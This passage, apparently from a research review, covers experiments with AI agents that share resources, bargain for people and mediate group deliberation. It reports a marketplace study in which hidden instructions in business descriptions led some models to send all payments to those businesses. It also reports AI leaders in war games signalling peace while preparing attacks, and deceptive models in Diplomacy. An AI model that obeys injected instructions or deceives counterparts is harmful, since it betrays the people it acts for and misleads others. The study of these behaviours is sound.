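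A shared reserve of 100 units raised survival on the third lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. In ten of the eleven successful runs, the agents used it to keep all five members. The lake ended up seven units a round short of what the group needed, so the reserve was large enough to cover the gap for all twelve rounds. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed. They had money available, as a central bank does, but still had to agree on how to use it.

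Letting the models reason longer also raised survival to 27.5%, though every success involved a smaller group. The extra reasoning is a kind of built-in delay, and here it helped the agents accept a painful decision.

Rehm's game builds on GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that Piatti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Even the best model of early 2024 kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures arose because the models could not work out the long-term effects of what they took. It also points out that all of GovSim's agents had equal rights, whereas the parties to a real rescue may have very unequal power.

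Piatti and colleagues found that conversation was essential to the successes, because agents that could talk used less of the resource. But *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) argues that researchers still don't know whether conversation in games with conflict mainly helps agents cooperate or lets them manipulate one another. In Rehm's experiment, talk alone barely helped groups that were short of fish.

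*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes another aid in GovSim, a sentence telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. An agent about to withdraw its owner's deposit could receive a similar reminder, though the owner might still have reason to withdraw before others do.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of sharing. Rehm's 52.5% is close to the best result of 2024, but it is an average over eight models, several of them small, and his agents could starve. He did not test the most powerful models of 2026. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments where stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed even when they lost nothing by coordinating.

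Formal agreements look more promising. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation in games where each player gains by being selfish. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, contracts and mediation worked particularly well among capable models.

### Buying and selling for other people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to the everyday bargaining that Krier imagines, because real people owned the goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. A Claude agent with a $100 budget then bargained for each employee, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

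The typical item cost about $12, so many of these trades would probably not have happened if the employees had had to haggle themselves. This supports the claim that agents can make small bargains worthwhile. However, the participants were volunteers who worked for the model's developer, traded with colleagues and had agreed beforehand to honour the deals.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

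Participants with weaker agents hardly noticed that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in three. If owners can't tell that their agents are getting worse terms, asking them to approve each deal would do little to protect them.

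Speed gave an even larger advantage in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market run by researchers from Microsoft and Arizona State University. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and had to question the businesses' own agents to find the lowest price that met every requirement. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

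The agents did worse when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Every model also accepted the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying last. Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, but a bias this strong gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to improve their prices. Their agents would then compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do.

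Accepting the first offer could help in a bank run, because a quick, imperfect rescue may be better than a fair one that comes too late. But the first offer may also be deceptive. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses claim false awards, invent customer reviews or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions.

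#### Results from older models

Earlier models made cruder mistakes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over budget in nearly 12% of cases and sold below cost in nearly 8%. Most of the stronger models made each mistake less than 3% of the time.

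Weaker models also got worse deals when they bargained against the strong model DeepSeek-R1. Weak sellers earned 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did against a copy of itself, and weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more.

Buyer agents with generous budgets bargained less hard. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points larger at the tightest budget than at the most generous one. Part of this gap is automatic, since a buyer that can't afford the full price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the listed price.

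Some agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the game ended after thirty rounds. This wastes computing time in a shop, but during a bank run, depositors would keep withdrawing money while the agents haggled.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest AI negotiation competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning how friendly and sympathetic it told the agent to be.

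Warm agents reached more agreements but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more from each. In the lease and job negotiations, where each side could concede on one issue to gain on another, warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. Owners therefore had a selfish reason to choose warm agents, which counts against Hadfield and Koh's warning of a race to the bottom. Tough agents might do better if nearly everyone else's agent were warm, since they would meet less resistance.

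Project Deal, which used stronger models, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices. The choice of model mattered much more. People may therefore have less control over how their agents bargain than earlier results suggest.

Vaccaro and colleagues mention that Walmart began using an automated system from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. This shows that making bargaining easier can create deals, but both the supplier and the retailer have time to refuse.

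### Mediating between people

AI can also help people reach agreement without bargaining in their place. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants wrote down their opinions on a social or political question. One language model drafted statements of common ground, and a second predicted how strongly each person would support them. The group then criticised the result, and the system revised it.

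The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a clear but modest lead. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system weighed majority and minority opinions fairly at first but gave minorities too much weight after receiving the critiques. Tessler and colleagues thought the main benefit was fair mediation that saves time and can serve many groups, not mediation better than any human's.

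Later work has been more cautious. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI ran it. They saw no examples of the AI's work and might have changed their minds after trying it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the philosophical objection that a system that searches for consensus may undermine the free discussion that Habermas valued. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such tools work.

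Participants in these experiments approved a statement without giving anything up, whereas a government that accepts a ceasefire may have to withdraw troops and trust its enemy to do the same. The Habermas Machine also worked with opinions that people were willing to share, while the leaders in Fearon's examples hide their strength.

Mediation also moves at a human pace, since participants have to read the drafts, write critiques and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes removing this limit by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow far more people to take part, but they would lose the time in which participants in the British study changed their minds. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares AI advisers, coaches and stand-ins in group negotiations, warns that handing over a shared task can weaken people's awareness of what the others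 are doing and intend.

### Crashes and military crises

Nobody appears to have published a test in which AI agents negotiate during a market crash or make binding agreements in a military crisis. The game by Fu and colleagues simulates a bank run, but its agents bargained and withdrew in the same fixed rounds, so it could not show whether they would agree quickly enough in real time.

Payne's nuclear games are the closest military example. The AI leaders could not negotiate terms or sign agreements. They sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack, and their opponents learned to suspect a trick. Conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other credible. Payne also cites work on Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and may break them. Language models negotiated impressively in the game but showed a troubling tendency to deceive.

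A better test of a bank run would let withdrawals continue while the agents bargain. In the earlier example, a bank with 100 depositors and 20 in cash needs 80 signatures to be safe. If one agent withdraws every three seconds, the cash lasts a minute, and the main result would be how often the agents collected 80 signatures in that time. The test should include models from several companies. Some of the banks should be insolvent, because an arrangement that kept depositors in bad banks as readily as in good ones would do harm. Some trials should let agents break their promises, to measure how much success depended on enforcement. Others should have a notice period but no bargaining, to measure how much came from delay.

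A crash is harder to simulate because buyers and sellers can come and go, so it is unclear who has to agree. Researchers could recreate the sale of May 2010 and let the seller's agent look for long-term buyers before selling regardless of price. They would then compare how far prices fell with and without those talks. They would also need to check whether the agents it approached used the news to sell before it did.

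A military test would be most useful if it measured whether agents could tell honest messages from false ones. Payne's games already include accidents that only one side knows about. A researcher could add a channel for saying "that was an accident" and let leaders lie on it. If opponents believed 80% of the honest messages and 70% of the false ones, the channel would prevent much of the retaliation for accidents, but it would also let a deliberate attacker escape retaliation most of the time. Human players should face the same messages for comparison, since AI agents could be imperfect judges and still do better than frightened people.
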